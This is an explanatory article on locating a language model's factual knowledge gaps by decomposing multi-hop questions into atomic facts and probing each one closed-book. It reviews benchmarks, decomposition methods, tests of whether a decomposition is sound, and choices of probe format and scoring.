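# Finding a language model's knowledge gaps by breaking questions into atomic facts

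## What a knowledge probe is and why one wrong answer does not locate a gap

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Training adjusts numbers called weights, from which many facts can be recovered. A knowledge probe is a short question or fill-in-the-blank sentence that tests whether the model can produce one of these facts. Probes are useful because many questions depend on several facts, and a wrong answer to one does not show which fact the model lacked.

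The question "In what year was the author of *The Master and Margarita* born?" depends on two facts: the author is Mikhail Bulgakov, and Bulgakov was born in 1891. Suppose a model answers 1890. That answer fits two explanations equally well. The model may have the right author and be a year off, or it may have confused him with Boris Pasternak, another Russian novelist of the same generation, who was born in 1890.

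The model may also lack both facts and be guessing a plausible year for a Russian modernist. It may give both facts correctly when asked for them separately but fail to combine them, which is a composition failure. Or it may misread the question. An answer of 1966, when the novel began to appear in print, would suggest that the model took the question to be about the book. Asking about each fact separately considerably narrows down the possible causes.

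| Cause of the wrong answer | Asked who wrote *The Master and Margarita* | Asked when Mikhail Bulgakov was born |
|---|---|---|
| Author missing | wrong | right |
| Birth year missing | right | wrong |
| Both missing | wrong | wrong |
| Both known but not combined | right | right |
| Question misread | right | right |

The bottom two rows are identical, so the separate questions cannot tell a misreading from a failure to combine. (The table is also tidier than real models are. A "wrong" in it may hide a recall failure, where the model has stored the fact but cannot give it when asked in that particular way.)

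*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) provides indirect evidence on misreading. Liu, Fu and Wu gave models paragraphs to read and questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions need two to four facts each, and asked for the steps that lead to the answer. On two-fact questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B recovered 92% of the reference steps and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 97%. On four-fact questions, Llama recovered 59% and Claude 92%. These results don't measure misreading directly, because the automatic matching can miss correct steps that are worded differently. But they suggest that misreading is an unlikely cause of a wrong answer to a question as short as the Bulgakov one, and a more likely cause when a weaker model has to connect many facts.

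### The basic terms

A model answers *closed-book* when it has no search, documents or other tools and must rely on what it learned in training. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who has to memorize the material before the exam. The model draws on *parametric knowledge*, which is information held in its weights rather than in the prompt or search results. The restriction matters for diagnosis because, if the model could look up Bulgakov during the test, a right answer would show little more than that the search worked.

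The Bulgakov question is a *multi-hop question*, meaning that its answer depends on two or more facts, each called a *hop*. Bulgakov is the *bridge entity* because he is the answer to the hop about the author and the subject of the hop about the birth year. His name appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a wrong year reveals little about where the model went wrong.

An *atomic fact* is a single proposition that a tester can ask about and grade on its own. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly strict version, in which a fact links two entities in the order they appear in the source text, with the first as the subject. A direct question asks for the later entity, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. "In what year was Mikhail Bulgakov born?" works as a direct question, but its reverse, "Which novelist was born in 1891?",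 fails as written because Henry Miller is also a correct answer. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions failed their checks for a single clear answer.

A *probe* is a closed-book question or a sentence to complete that tests one atomic fact. One probe per fact is weak evidence, because a model can get a single wording right by luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore test each fact with several paraphrased probes and a sub-question that matches how the fact appears in the full chain.

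### Another method with the same name

In much of the research literature, "probing" means something quite different. A researcher runs text through a model, records the activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) and trains a second, much smaller program to predict some property of the text from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these *probing classifiers* as lightweight, often just logistic regression, with targets such as a word's part of speech. If the classifier predicts well, the activations contain information about the property.

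The model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the classifier and the model are trained separately, so a successful classifier establishes only a correlation. It may not establish even that much about the model, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can memorize its training examples. As one control, Belinkov describes shuffling the labels at random and checking how well the classifier still performs.

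Probing by questions has roughly the opposite strengths. It observes the model's output, needs few resources, and works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see. But it does not show the internal process that produced the output. Barez and colleagues also warn that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, which applies directly to missing facts. From here on, "probe" means a question or a sentence to complete.

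### Early history

Factual probing in this sense took shape when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) released a test called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took facts from existing databases, wrote a sentence template by hand for each type of relation, and blanked out the final word, as in "Dante was born in ___". They count a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank correctly. The strongest model they tested was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. It was right 74.5% of the time on one-to-one relations such as countries and capitals, 16.1% on birthplaces and 1.4% on birth dates. Always giving the most common birth date in the test would have scored 1.9%, so the best model did no better than a fixed guess on the kind of fact needed for the second hop of the Bulgakov question.

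Petroni and colleagues regarded such scores as a lower bound, since a different template might have drawn out a fact that theirs missed. That is reasonable, but the scores can also overstate what a model knows. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews experiments in which BERT's accuracy dropped sharply after researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the sentence, and others in which BERT could guess from shallow cues in the wording. In one of LAMA's examples, BERT-large's top five candidates for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were all Italian cities, with Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence. Someone who had never heard of Conti could produce the same list from his name.

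Roberts and colleagues used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They trained versions of Google's T5 model, with up to about 11 billion parameters, to answer trivia and web-search questions closed-book, meaning with only the question as input. Accuracy rose with model size on every dataset. A year later, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) identified two difficulties, remembering the details and using them to answer a question. Researchers have therefore distinguished between storing a fact and being able to use it for almost as long as they have run closed-book tests.

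### The 2019 work on missing facts

The idea of naming the missing fact in a multi-hop question also dates from 2019, though the gap was of a different kind. *What's Missing* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2019) uses OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that each rest on one "core" fact from a list of about 1,300. One question asks which object would let the most heat travel through, and the choices include a new pair of jeans and a steel spoon. The core fact is that metal lets heat travel through, and the knowledge gap is the missing fact that a steel spoon is made of metal.

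Khot and colleagues examined the extra facts needed to answer 75 questions and sorted the gaps by what they connect. In 86% of the questions, there was a gap between the core fact and the answer, as with the spoon. In 44%, there was a gap between the question and the core fact. For example, to apply a fact about liquids to a question about Kool-Aid, a system needs to know that Kool-Aid is a liquid. Some questions had both kinds of gap. Under 20% had a gap where the core fact is used to rephrase the question. If "the blue planet" refers to Earth, a question about the blue planet's satellite becomes one about Earth's satellite, and the system still has to know that this is the Moon. The Bulgakov question is closest to this last pattern, because its first fact replaces "the author" with a name.

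They then built GapQA, a system that tries to fill the gap between the core fact and the answer. It picks out a key phrase in the core fact ("metal"), then searches a database of common-sense relations and a collection of 14 million science-related sentences for links between that phrase and each answer choice. It scores the choices by whether the link fits. They trained it on key phrases and missing relations marked by crowd workers. On questions with short answers, GapQA scored 64.4%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier system given the same core fact.

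The earlier system did not target the knowledge gap, and giving it extra facts from a general common-sense collection lowered its score from 57.9% to 49.7%. GapQA, which does target the gap, scored 60.9% with the same collection. Finding the right link was still hard. Of 40 errors that Khot and colleagues examined, 55% came from scoring the relations wrongly, often because of distracting facts about a wrong choice.

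"Steel spoons are made of metal" was missing from the text supplied to the system, but nobody tested whether a model already held it in its weights, so the example does not show a gap in a model's own knowledge. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) also examines gaps in supplied text. It uses a language model as judge to check whether the retrieved passages contain the fact needed at each hop. On MuSiQue, the judge found the hop answerable 49.1% of the time, while simple text matching gave 59.8%. Text matching can give a higher figure because a passage may mention Bulgakov without giving his birth year.

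### Multi-hop questions without a book

Splitting questions into hops was also first used to help with reading comprehension. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) formed sub-questions by copying a phrase from the original question and lightly editing it, as one could do with "the author of *The Master and Margarita*" in the Bulgakov question. Within a few years, researchers were using closed-book tests to compare a model's answers to the whole question with its answers to the parts.

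An early study, *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022), tested UnifiedQA, a model based on T5, on thousands of two-hop questions and on each hop separately. When the model answered both hops correctly, it still got the whole question wrong 15% of the time. In one case, the model correctly answered that Corona Light comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was Mexico's president in 2011. But when asked who was president in 2011 of the country where the beer is made, it named Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

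The reverse also happened. When the model got only the second hop right, it still answered 46% of the whole questions correctly. For example, it named the Indianapolis Colts as the winner of a 2006 championship that the Seattle Seahawks won, but it named the Seahawks' stadium when asked where the winner plays. This is partly because some first hops had several correct answers and the model did not need all of them. Whether the model answers the whole question correctly is therefore not a reliable guide to how it did on the parts.

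The drop in accuracy from single-hop to multi-hop questions is called the compositionality gap, a term Yu and colleagues credit to Press and colleagues (2023). Models have since improved a great deal, but unevenly. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on closed-book multi-hop questions. On Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 84.6% correctly, while the small open model Mistral 7B answered 15.6% correctly. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% correctly and got nearly half the questions wrong.

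### Why the cause matters

Failing to store a fact and failing to recall it lower an accuracy score in the same way, but they call for different repairs. If the model never stored Bulgakov's birth year, the repair is a search tool, training on text that contains the year, or perhaps a larger model that retains more of its training text. If the model stored the year but cannot recall it on demand, training it on another biography may help little. Calderon and colleagues argue that failures to store a fact call for changes to pretraining, the long initial phase on raw text, whereas failures to recall one call for changes to the later training phases, which shape how a model uses what it has stored.

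A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to combine facts it knows. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multi-hop questions about dates. This cut its composition failures on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 percentage points, while its knowledge of the individual facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. Someone who mistook the original errors for ignorance of dates would have taught the model more dates instead.

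Even within missing facts, it matters which one. A search for Bulgakov's birthday does nothing for a model that believes Pasternak wrote the novel.

### The procedure

The method has four steps.

1. Decompose the question into sub-questions, in order, whose answers together give the final answer. For the running example these are "Who wrote *The Master and Margarita*?" and "In what year was Mikhail Bulgakov born?" The tester puts the correct name into the later question, so that a mistake about the author cannot spoil the test of the birth year.
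2. Probe the model closed-book on each atomic fact, in a fresh conversation each time and preferably in several wordings.
3. Compare the results with the model's answer to the whole question. If it names Bulgakov but gives 1890 as his birth year, suspicion falls on the birth year. If it gets both right and the whole question wrong, the trouble lies in combining or reading.
4. Check the suspicion by adding the suspect fact to the prompt and asking the whole question again. If the answer is now right, the tester has a *located gap*: a fact that the model failed to give when probed, and whose supply repairs the whole answer.

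The check is useful, but it gives stronger evidence for some hops than for others. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that every version of nanochat, a family of small open models, became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from the model's own training data. Some of any such gain comes from reading the answer in the prompt. If a model is told that Bulgakov wrote the novel, it still has to supply 1891 itself, so a corrected answer is good evidence that the author was the missing fact. But a model told that Bulgakov was born in 1891 can copy the year from the prompt without connecting him to the novel.

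## Breaking a question into atomic facts

The Bulgakov question is easy to split because it is a chain of two facts. Questions with other structures are harder to split, and a mistake in splitting can later look like a gap in the model's knowledge.

### Shapes of question

In a chain, each sub-question after the first is about an earlier answer. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, gives the example "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The first president was Sam Nujoma, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him.

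An intersection question asks for something that meets two independent conditions, and a comparison question compares the same property of two things. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* sorted 184 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia pages. Chain questions made up 47%, intersection questions 23% and comparison questions 22%, while the other 8% fit none of these types.

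Answering some questions requires a list of facts and then a calculation. *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 1,315 time-consuming questions, many of this kind. In the table, "#1" stands for the answer to sub-question 1.

| Shape | Question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | 1. Who was the first President of Namibia? 2. Who succeeded #1? |
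| Intersection | Which actor and comedian from *The Office* starred in *Stories USA*? | 1. Which actors and comedians starred in *Stories USA*? 2. Which actors and comedians were in *The Office*? 3. Who is in both #1 and #2? |
| Comparison | Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf? | 1. When was Emma Bull born? 2. When was Virginia Woolf born? 3. Which is earlier, #1 or #2? |
| List, then calculation | Which Nobel Prize category has the fewest Asian-born recipients? | 1. What are the Nobel Prize categories? 2. Who has won a prize in each of #1? 3. Where was each of #2 born? 4. Which of #2 have a birthplace in Asia, going by #3? 5. How many of #4 are there in each of #1? 6. Which of #1 has the lowest number in #5? |

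Only some of these steps are facts that a probe can test. Others, such as comparing two years, finding a name on two lists or counting, are operations on facts. For MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues had people answer the steps that require looking something up and used small computer programs for the rest.

The shape also affects whether a wrong fact makes the answer wrong. In a chain, the wrong president leads to the wrong successor. In the comparison, a model that dates Woolf's birth to 1890 instead of 1882 still gives the right answer, because Bull was born in 1954. The Nobel question draws on 871 Wikipedia pages, and one wrong birthplace among them may not change which category comes last. So a model can fail a probe on a fact that did not cause its wrong answer.

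Intersections cause a more practical problem, because their separate parts can have many correct answers. If a model is asked "Which actors and comedians were in *The Office*?" and names a different cast member than the one the tester has in mind, it has not shown ignorance. The tester already knows the answer to the full question, so it is better to ask whether that person appeared in each production.

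Real questions also mix the shapes. One MuSiQue question asks when the establishment that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean lies. A model has to work out separately that the establishment is McDonald's and that Horndean is in England before it can find the year, 1974. Trivedi and colleagues draw such questions as graphs, with an arrow from each sub-question to any later one that uses its answer. MuSiQue has six graph shapes.

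### A published decomposition that can create a false gap

Researchers write placeholders in several ways, including "#1" and "ANS". Madhwal and colleagues, who compare models' direct answers with their step-by-step ones, use a more formal notation that also specifies the type of answer each line should return. For example, they break "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" into three lines, lightly simplified here.

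1. answer_1 (a list): Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
2. answer_2 (a list): What is the capital city of {answer_1}?
3. answer_3 (a single text): Which is the northernmost city among {answer_2}?

A program replaces each placeholder with the earlier answer before it sends the next question. The term "founding member" has two common meanings. The European Commission lists six countries that founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and two more communities in 1957: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The European Union's history page calls them "the 6 founding countries".

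The Union has had its present name only since 1 November 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty came into force. The European Central Bank lists the treaty's twelve signatories as the six plus Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. Milestone Documents' reference article *Treaty on European Union* calls them the "founding nations".

"Capital" is ambiguous too. West Germany's capital in the 1950s was Bonn, at about 50.7° north, and Germany's is now Berlin, at about 52.5°. Amsterdam's latitude is between the two, at about 52.4°, which puts it less than 20 kilometres further south than Berlin. Copenhagen, at about 55.7°, is farther north than all three.

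| Meaning of "founding member" | Capitals at the founding | Capitals now |
|---|---|---|
| The six of the 1950s | Netherlands (Amsterdam) | Germany (Berlin) |
| The twelve of 1993 | Denmark (Copenhagen) | Denmark (Copenhagen) |

Suppose the tester's answer key says Germany, but the model answers Denmark, based on the list of twelve. When the tester asks for the founding members, the model lists those twelve countries, and the tester marks this wrong. The tester then puts the list of six into the prompt, and the model answers Germany. This meets the previous section's definition of a located gap, but the model may have been able to give both lists all along. In that case, supplying the six only clarified which list the tester meant, and the final check confirms a gap that does not exist.

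A different misreading produces a false composition failure. If the model uses the six countries' capitals at the time, it answers the Netherlands. When the tester asks what the capital of Germany is, it answers Berlin, because this question is in the present tense. The model therefore gets the whole question wrong despite answering every probe correctly.

The third line is a comparison, and a model is unlikely to have memorized a ranking of these capitals by latitude. It has to work the ranking out from what it knows about where the cities are, so if it picks Amsterdam over Berlin, the facts to probe are the two latitudes. The line also returns a city, although the answer to the original question is a country, so a tester who graded only this last line would be comparing "Berlin" with "Germany". Madhwal and colleagues avoid this by finishing with a prompt that shows the model the original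 question and the chain of answers.

Rewording the question removes most of this ambiguity. Each phrase has only one reading in this version: "Which of the six countries that signed the 1951 coal and steel treaty has the northernmost capital today?"

Madhwal and colleagues removed ambiguous questions by hand, but at least two of the errors they print seem to involve ambiguous questions they missed. One question asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, working step by step, named Lahore and gave 1,772 square kilometres, while the reference answer was 310. Madhwal and colleagues class this as a knowledge gap. But Punjab is both a Pakistani province, where the largest city is Lahore, and an Indian state, where the largest city is Ludhiana. The reference figure appears to be for Ludhiana.

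The other question asks for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered Salesforce Tower when it worked step by step, but the reference answer is the Wilshire Grand Center. The researchers attribute the error to outdated information. However, Salesforce Tower has the higher roof, and the Wilshire Grand Center is taller only if its spire counts.

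### Where decompositions come from

The easiest way to get sub-questions is to use a dataset that already includes them. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by taking single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joining two when the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. Each of the roughly 25,000 questions therefore comes with its sub-questions and their answers. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions.

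MuSiQue was designed for reading comprehension, which causes two difficulties for closed-book use. First, the sub-questions were written with a passage in view, and some are ambiguous without it. One chain ends with "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" and the reference answer is 1805, but Napoleon occupied Vienna again in 1809, so a model that answers 1809 is also right. Second, the construction rules aim to exclude sub-questions that a strong model could answer without the passage. That makes sense for a reading test, but it skews the dataset towards facts that the models of 2021 did not know. This may be part of the reason GPT-5.1 still gets nearly half of MuSiQue wrong closed-book.

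In *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) built the BREAK dataset from the top down, by paying crowd workers to split existing questions into steps. The 83,978 examples came from ten datasets about texts, images and databases. The workers wrote the steps in Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), a notation in which every step begins with "Return" and performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering, counting or comparing. For example, "How many states border Colorado?" becomes "Return Colorado", "Return border states of #1" and "Return the number of #2".

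To keep the wording consistent, the workers could use only words from the question, a short list of function words and references to earlier steps. Experts checked a sample of 500 decompositions and judged 97.4% correct, including 3.6% that were not fully split. The workers had the most trouble with superlatives. For a question about the biggest sphere in a picture, one worker filtered for "the biggest" without a step that returned the sizes.

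BREAK is seriously limited for probing because it gives a reference answer only for the whole question. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out that the intermediate steps have no reference answers, so a tester would have to research each one. MoNaCo uses the same notation and supplies about 90,000 intermediate answers. Its creators had to correct 14% of the decompositions that workers wrote, mainly for syntax errors and for steps that could not be answered from Wikipedia.

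A tester can also start from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Joining two triples gives a two-hop question whose decomposition the tester already knows. *ConRAG* (2026) describes 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of 192,606 questions built this way. Some of its questions merge two relations under one of 28 logical rules. For example, "father" followed by "father" becomes "paternal grandfather", so the wording no longer shows that there is a person in between.

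Questions generated this way can be garbled, so *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses a separate model to split each question back into single hops and discards the question if the hops do not match the original facts. For example, a question about the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship should split into one hop for his country, France, and another for France's continent. Another model then checks whether the question has only one answer, which rules out wordings such as "Name a country associated with this person". These checks would catch a missing step but are less likely to catch an ambiguous phrase like "founding member" if both models interpret it the same way.

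For questions without annotations, Madhwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the decompositions, then checked each one by hand. Across their six datasets, they dropped 55 of 1,488 questions because they were ambiguous, time-dependent or badly decomposed. HotpotQA had the highest share of dropped questions, at 8.7%.

### How well models decompose questions without help

Models have become much better at decomposing questions. The program that Wolfson and colleagues trained on BREAK in 2020 correctly decomposed 54% of the questions they checked by hand. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, decompose 120 questions and judged 103 (85.8%) of the results valid. The two studies used different questions and criteria, so these figures are better evidence that models improved than of how much. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better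 still at recovering reference steps, but it was given the source paragraphs.

Even with an 86% success rate, about one question in seven would get a faulty list of facts, so the lists would need checking before they are used to diagnose knowledge gaps.

Counting steps is a poor way to check whether a question has been broken down well. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compared the number of sub-questions its method produced with the number of triples behind each 2WikiMultiHopQA question. The counts matched for 46.4% of questions, while the method produced one sub-question too many for 39.2% and one too few for 12.4%. Final answers were best with one sub-question too many, with an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.686, compared with 0.479 when the counts matched and 0.408 with one too few.

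One possible explanation is that triples record only facts. The question about Bull and Woolf depends on two birth dates, but a complete decomposition also includes a third step that compares them. An "extra" step may therefore often be one the question needs.

*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) sorts the errors that search systems make when a model has to plan and answer sub-questions. A plan may leave out a hop. For example, one system had to find the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, but it planned to look up the composer's label instead. Models also put steps in the wrong order, fail to replace a placeholder with the name they just found, or lose track of facts already in the prompt.

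Kang and Li's own system writes one sub-question at a time, using the answers found so far, instead of planning them all in advance. A tester does not need this precaution, because they have the reference answers and can fill in each placeholder correctly. A missing hop is the more dangerous error for a tester, because no probe will test the fact that the plan left out.

The strongest models of late 2026 probably plan better than those in these studies, but even a perfect planner could not tell which meaning of "founding member" the answer key uses.

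### Testing a decomposition

A good decomposition has to be equivalent to the original question. Let $q$ be the question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ the sub-questions in order. The correct answer to each sub-question, with earlier answers filled in where needed, is

$$a_i = \mathrm{ans}\big(q_i[a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}]\big),$$

and the last one must satisfy $a_k = a^*$. This catches the mismatch between Berlin and Germany. But matching answers do not guarantee that the questions mean the same thing. "In what year was the author of *Heart of a Dog* born?" also leads to 1891, because Bulgakov wrote that book too.

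Checking a split therefore requires comparing the meanings. In *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026), a split passes if answering the parts in order recovers the intent of the whole without adding, omitting or reordering any essential condition. A model checks this, and the system allows one attempt at repair.

The other two tests concern the facts. Let $E = \{e_1, \dots, e_n\}$ be the set of atomic facts, and let $LM(\cdot)$ be the answer a language model gives to the text in brackets. The facts are sufficient if

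$$LM(q, E) = a^*,$$

and each of them is necessary if

$$LM(q, E \setminus \{e_i\}) \neq a^* \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In words, the model answers correctly when the prompt contains all the facts and incorrectly when any one is missing. The formulas come from *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), which used them to build WebDetective, a benchmark for search agents. The paper also requires $LM(q) \neq a^*$, so that the model cannot answer from memory alone.

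That condition matters because the result of the necessity test depends on what the model already knows as well as on the decomposition. If a model already knows that Bulgakov wrote *The Master and Margarita*, removing this fact from the prompt doesn't change its answer, and the test wrongly labels the fact unnecessary. The same error can occur when the remaining facts contain the answer, since a model can copy Bulgakov's birth year from the prompt even when the prompt no longer names him as the author.

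Trivedi and colleagues found the same weakness in HotpotQA. One question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied text described only one person as best known for a satirical novel, so a model could find the book without identifying Kurt Vonnegut. Their remedy is to test the link between two hops. They mask the earlier answer in the later sub-question and require that a strong model then fails:

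$$M\big(q_i^{m_j}; C\big) \neq a_i.$$

Here $q_i^{m_j}$ is sub-question $i$ with the answer to sub-question $j$ hidden, and $C$ is the supplied text. The text contains distracting passages, so a model cannot succeed by picking the only candidate. For the same reason, the tester in the Bulgakov example could add the birth years of several other Russian novelists to the prompt.

Questions that rank a list fail the necessity test for a different reason. For example, if a question ranks the six founding members by their present capitals, the answer is still Germany without the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy. It is reasonable to probe whether a model knows that fact, but not knowing it would not explain a wrong answer.

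Questions that pass the automatic tests can still be flawed. For WebDetective, two researchers reviewed about 450 questions that had passed all the tests and kept 200, or about 44%. Some of the rejected chains did not address the question, and others were missing a logical link. The reviewers also rejected questions whose wording hinted at the reasoning path, because that benchmark specifically required questions without such hints. A tester who wants only a sound decomposition would reject fewer questions.

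### How small a fact should be

Researchers who fact-check long texts face a similar problem, because they first have to split each text into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires each claim to contain a single proposition, make sense without the other claims, and not repeat any of them. Its example is a sentence that dates Albert Einstein's paper on special relativity to 1905 and his Nobel Prize to 1921. Splitting the sentence at "and" gives two claims, but the second begins with "He" and doesn't make sense on its own until the system replaces "He" with Einstein's name.

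The repaired claim is still not ready to use as a probe. The Nobel committee awarded Einstein the 1921 prize in November 1922, so "When did Einstein receive the Nobel Prize?" has two defensible answers. The first claim, about relativity, contains one proposition but supports at least two probes, one asking who published the theory and one asking when, and a model could answer only one of them correctly. To diagnose a gap, the tester therefore has to choose which part of the fact the model must supply. In a chain, that is the part the next hop needs.

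Splitting further does not always help. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting does not reliably improve fact-checking, and that the effect depends on the length of the text and the strength of the checking model. In search, when Kim and colleagues made their system split every question, even when it didn't need to, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 3.4 percentage points. They argue that coarse questions mix up several conditions, while very fine ones lose conditions that belong together.

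QDMR has a fine and a coarse version. In the fine version, asking for Jane's date of birth takes two steps, "return Jane" and "return birthdate of #1". The coarse version, which Wolfson and colleagues call high-level, merges them into one. The coarse version suits probing better, since "return Jane" doesn't test any knowledge. MoNaCo sizes its intermediate questions so that the answer to each lies on a single Wikipedia page. A closed-book test has no source pages, so a workable rule is to stop splitting when a sub-question has one short answer and can be answered without looking up anything else first.

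Small facts easily lose their context. Kang and Li call a sub-question self-contained when it identifies everything it asks about, either by name or by a description that needs no further lookup. "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" is self-contained, but it would not be if "that sea" replaced "the North Sea". A probe may also need a date or a definition, as the European Union example shows. "What was the capital of West Germany in 1957?" is longer than "What is the capital of Germany?", but it has only one answer.

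### Questions with several valid routes

A question can have several decompositions that pass every test. One question in MuSiQue is what currency people use where Billy Giles died. The reference decomposition goes from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling, but going through the United Kingdom instead of Northern Ireland works just as well. The reference sub-question, "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?", even states that Belfast is in the UK, which is the first step of the other route. Similarly, a model can work out someone's paternal grandfather from two facts about fathers, or it may have read the grandfather's name directly.

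*Demystifying Deep Search* gives a more elaborate example, a question asking which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The reference route goes through *Jonathan David*, the single that had the song as a B-side. Another route goes through the band, Belle and Sebastian, whose releases include a compilation of B-sides, *Push Barman to Open Old Wounds*. A model with no knowledge of the single could still find the right album by this route.

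To allow for this, a tester can write down the set of facts $E_r$ that each route $r$ needs. If $K$ is the set of facts the model can give when asked, the model has enough knowledge to answer when

$$E_r \subseteq K \quad \text{for at least one route } r.$$

A fact is then strictly necessary only if it belongs to every $E_r$. In the Billy Giles question, this is true of the fact that he died in Belfast, but not of the fact about Northern Ireland. The list of routes may be incomplete, so a fact that looks necessary is still only a candidate for the gap when the model fails its probe. If the model fails that probe but answers the whole question correctly, an unlisted route is one of the first explanations to check.

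## Asking a model for one fact and scoring its answers

After breaking a question into atomic facts, the tester asks the model for each fact and decides whether its answers are right. Either step can produce a false gap, where the model knows a fact but appears not to. For example, a model that knows Bulgakov's birth year may fail because it happens to give a different year on that attempt, because the prompt encourages it to decline to answer, or because the grader rejects the way it writes the date.

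### The form of the probe

Calderon and colleagues test each fact in ten ways. Here are four of them for the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club:

| Form | Probe |
|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at ___ |
| Direct question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? |
| Direct question, reworded | Where was Oasis's first show? |
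| Reverse question | Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club? |

Sentence completion is the format closest to how facts appear in a model's training text. But chat models are further trained to answer questions, and most sentences can continue in several true ways. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the artisan Dirk van Erp that should end with "coppersmith". A model might instead continue it with "noted for his distinctive work", and the tester then can't tell whether the model's knowledge includes his trade. A direct question avoids this problem.

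The question should also specify the level of detail, so that it has only one good answer. "In what year was Bulgakov born?" is better than "When was Bulgakov born?", which has at least three good answers: 1891, 15 May 1891, and 3 May 1891 by the Julian calendar that Russia then used.

Multiple choice is a weaker test because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered the reverse questions correctly for 74.0% of the facts it had stored when it had to produce the answer, and for 90.7% when it could pick from four options. A multi-hop question offers no options for the bridge entity, so the 74.0% figure better reflects the recall it requires.

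The answer options also provide clues. One of the multiple-choice questions asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, and two of the wrong options are former members of that other band. A model that can rule those two out has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Each probe should ask for a fact in the direction the original question uses it. The Bulgakov question goes from the novel to the author and from the author to the year, so a model that cannot get from the author back to the novel can still answer it. Failing that reverse probe would not explain a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model can give it in both directions, which is reasonable for a general measure of knowledge but stricter than this question requires.

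Reverse questions are also hard to write. Calderon and colleagues dropped 31.5% of their facts because the direct question and its reverse did not form a valid, non-trivial pair.

### Thinking and "I don't know"

With thinking on, a model can work out a fact that it cannot recall. For example, it could work out Bulgakov's birth year if it knew that he died in March 1940 at the age of 48 and that his birthday was in May. This is not a problem if the model could also think when it answered the whole question, because it could have worked out the fact there too. The simplest rule is to use the same thinking setting for the whole question and the single-fact questions. Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off to test whether a model has stored a fact, because a model can derive a fact it hasn't stored.

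Telling a model to think step by step does not always help it recall single facts. When Yu and colleagues did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, its reliability on historical dates fell from 89.9% to 79.7%. The real drop may be smaller, because they describe the first figure as a share of probes and the second as a share of facts, which is usually a stricter count. The test also compared a little reasoning with more reasoning, because their standard prompt already asked for one to four sentences of it.

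Researchers disagree about whether to let the model decline to answer. Madhwal and colleagues tell the model to always give its single best answer. Yu and colleagues let it reply that it has insufficient evidence, but they mark that reply wrong when the question is about a real fact from before the model's training data ends. Calderon and colleagues ask only for the answer and leave any "I don't know" out of the score.

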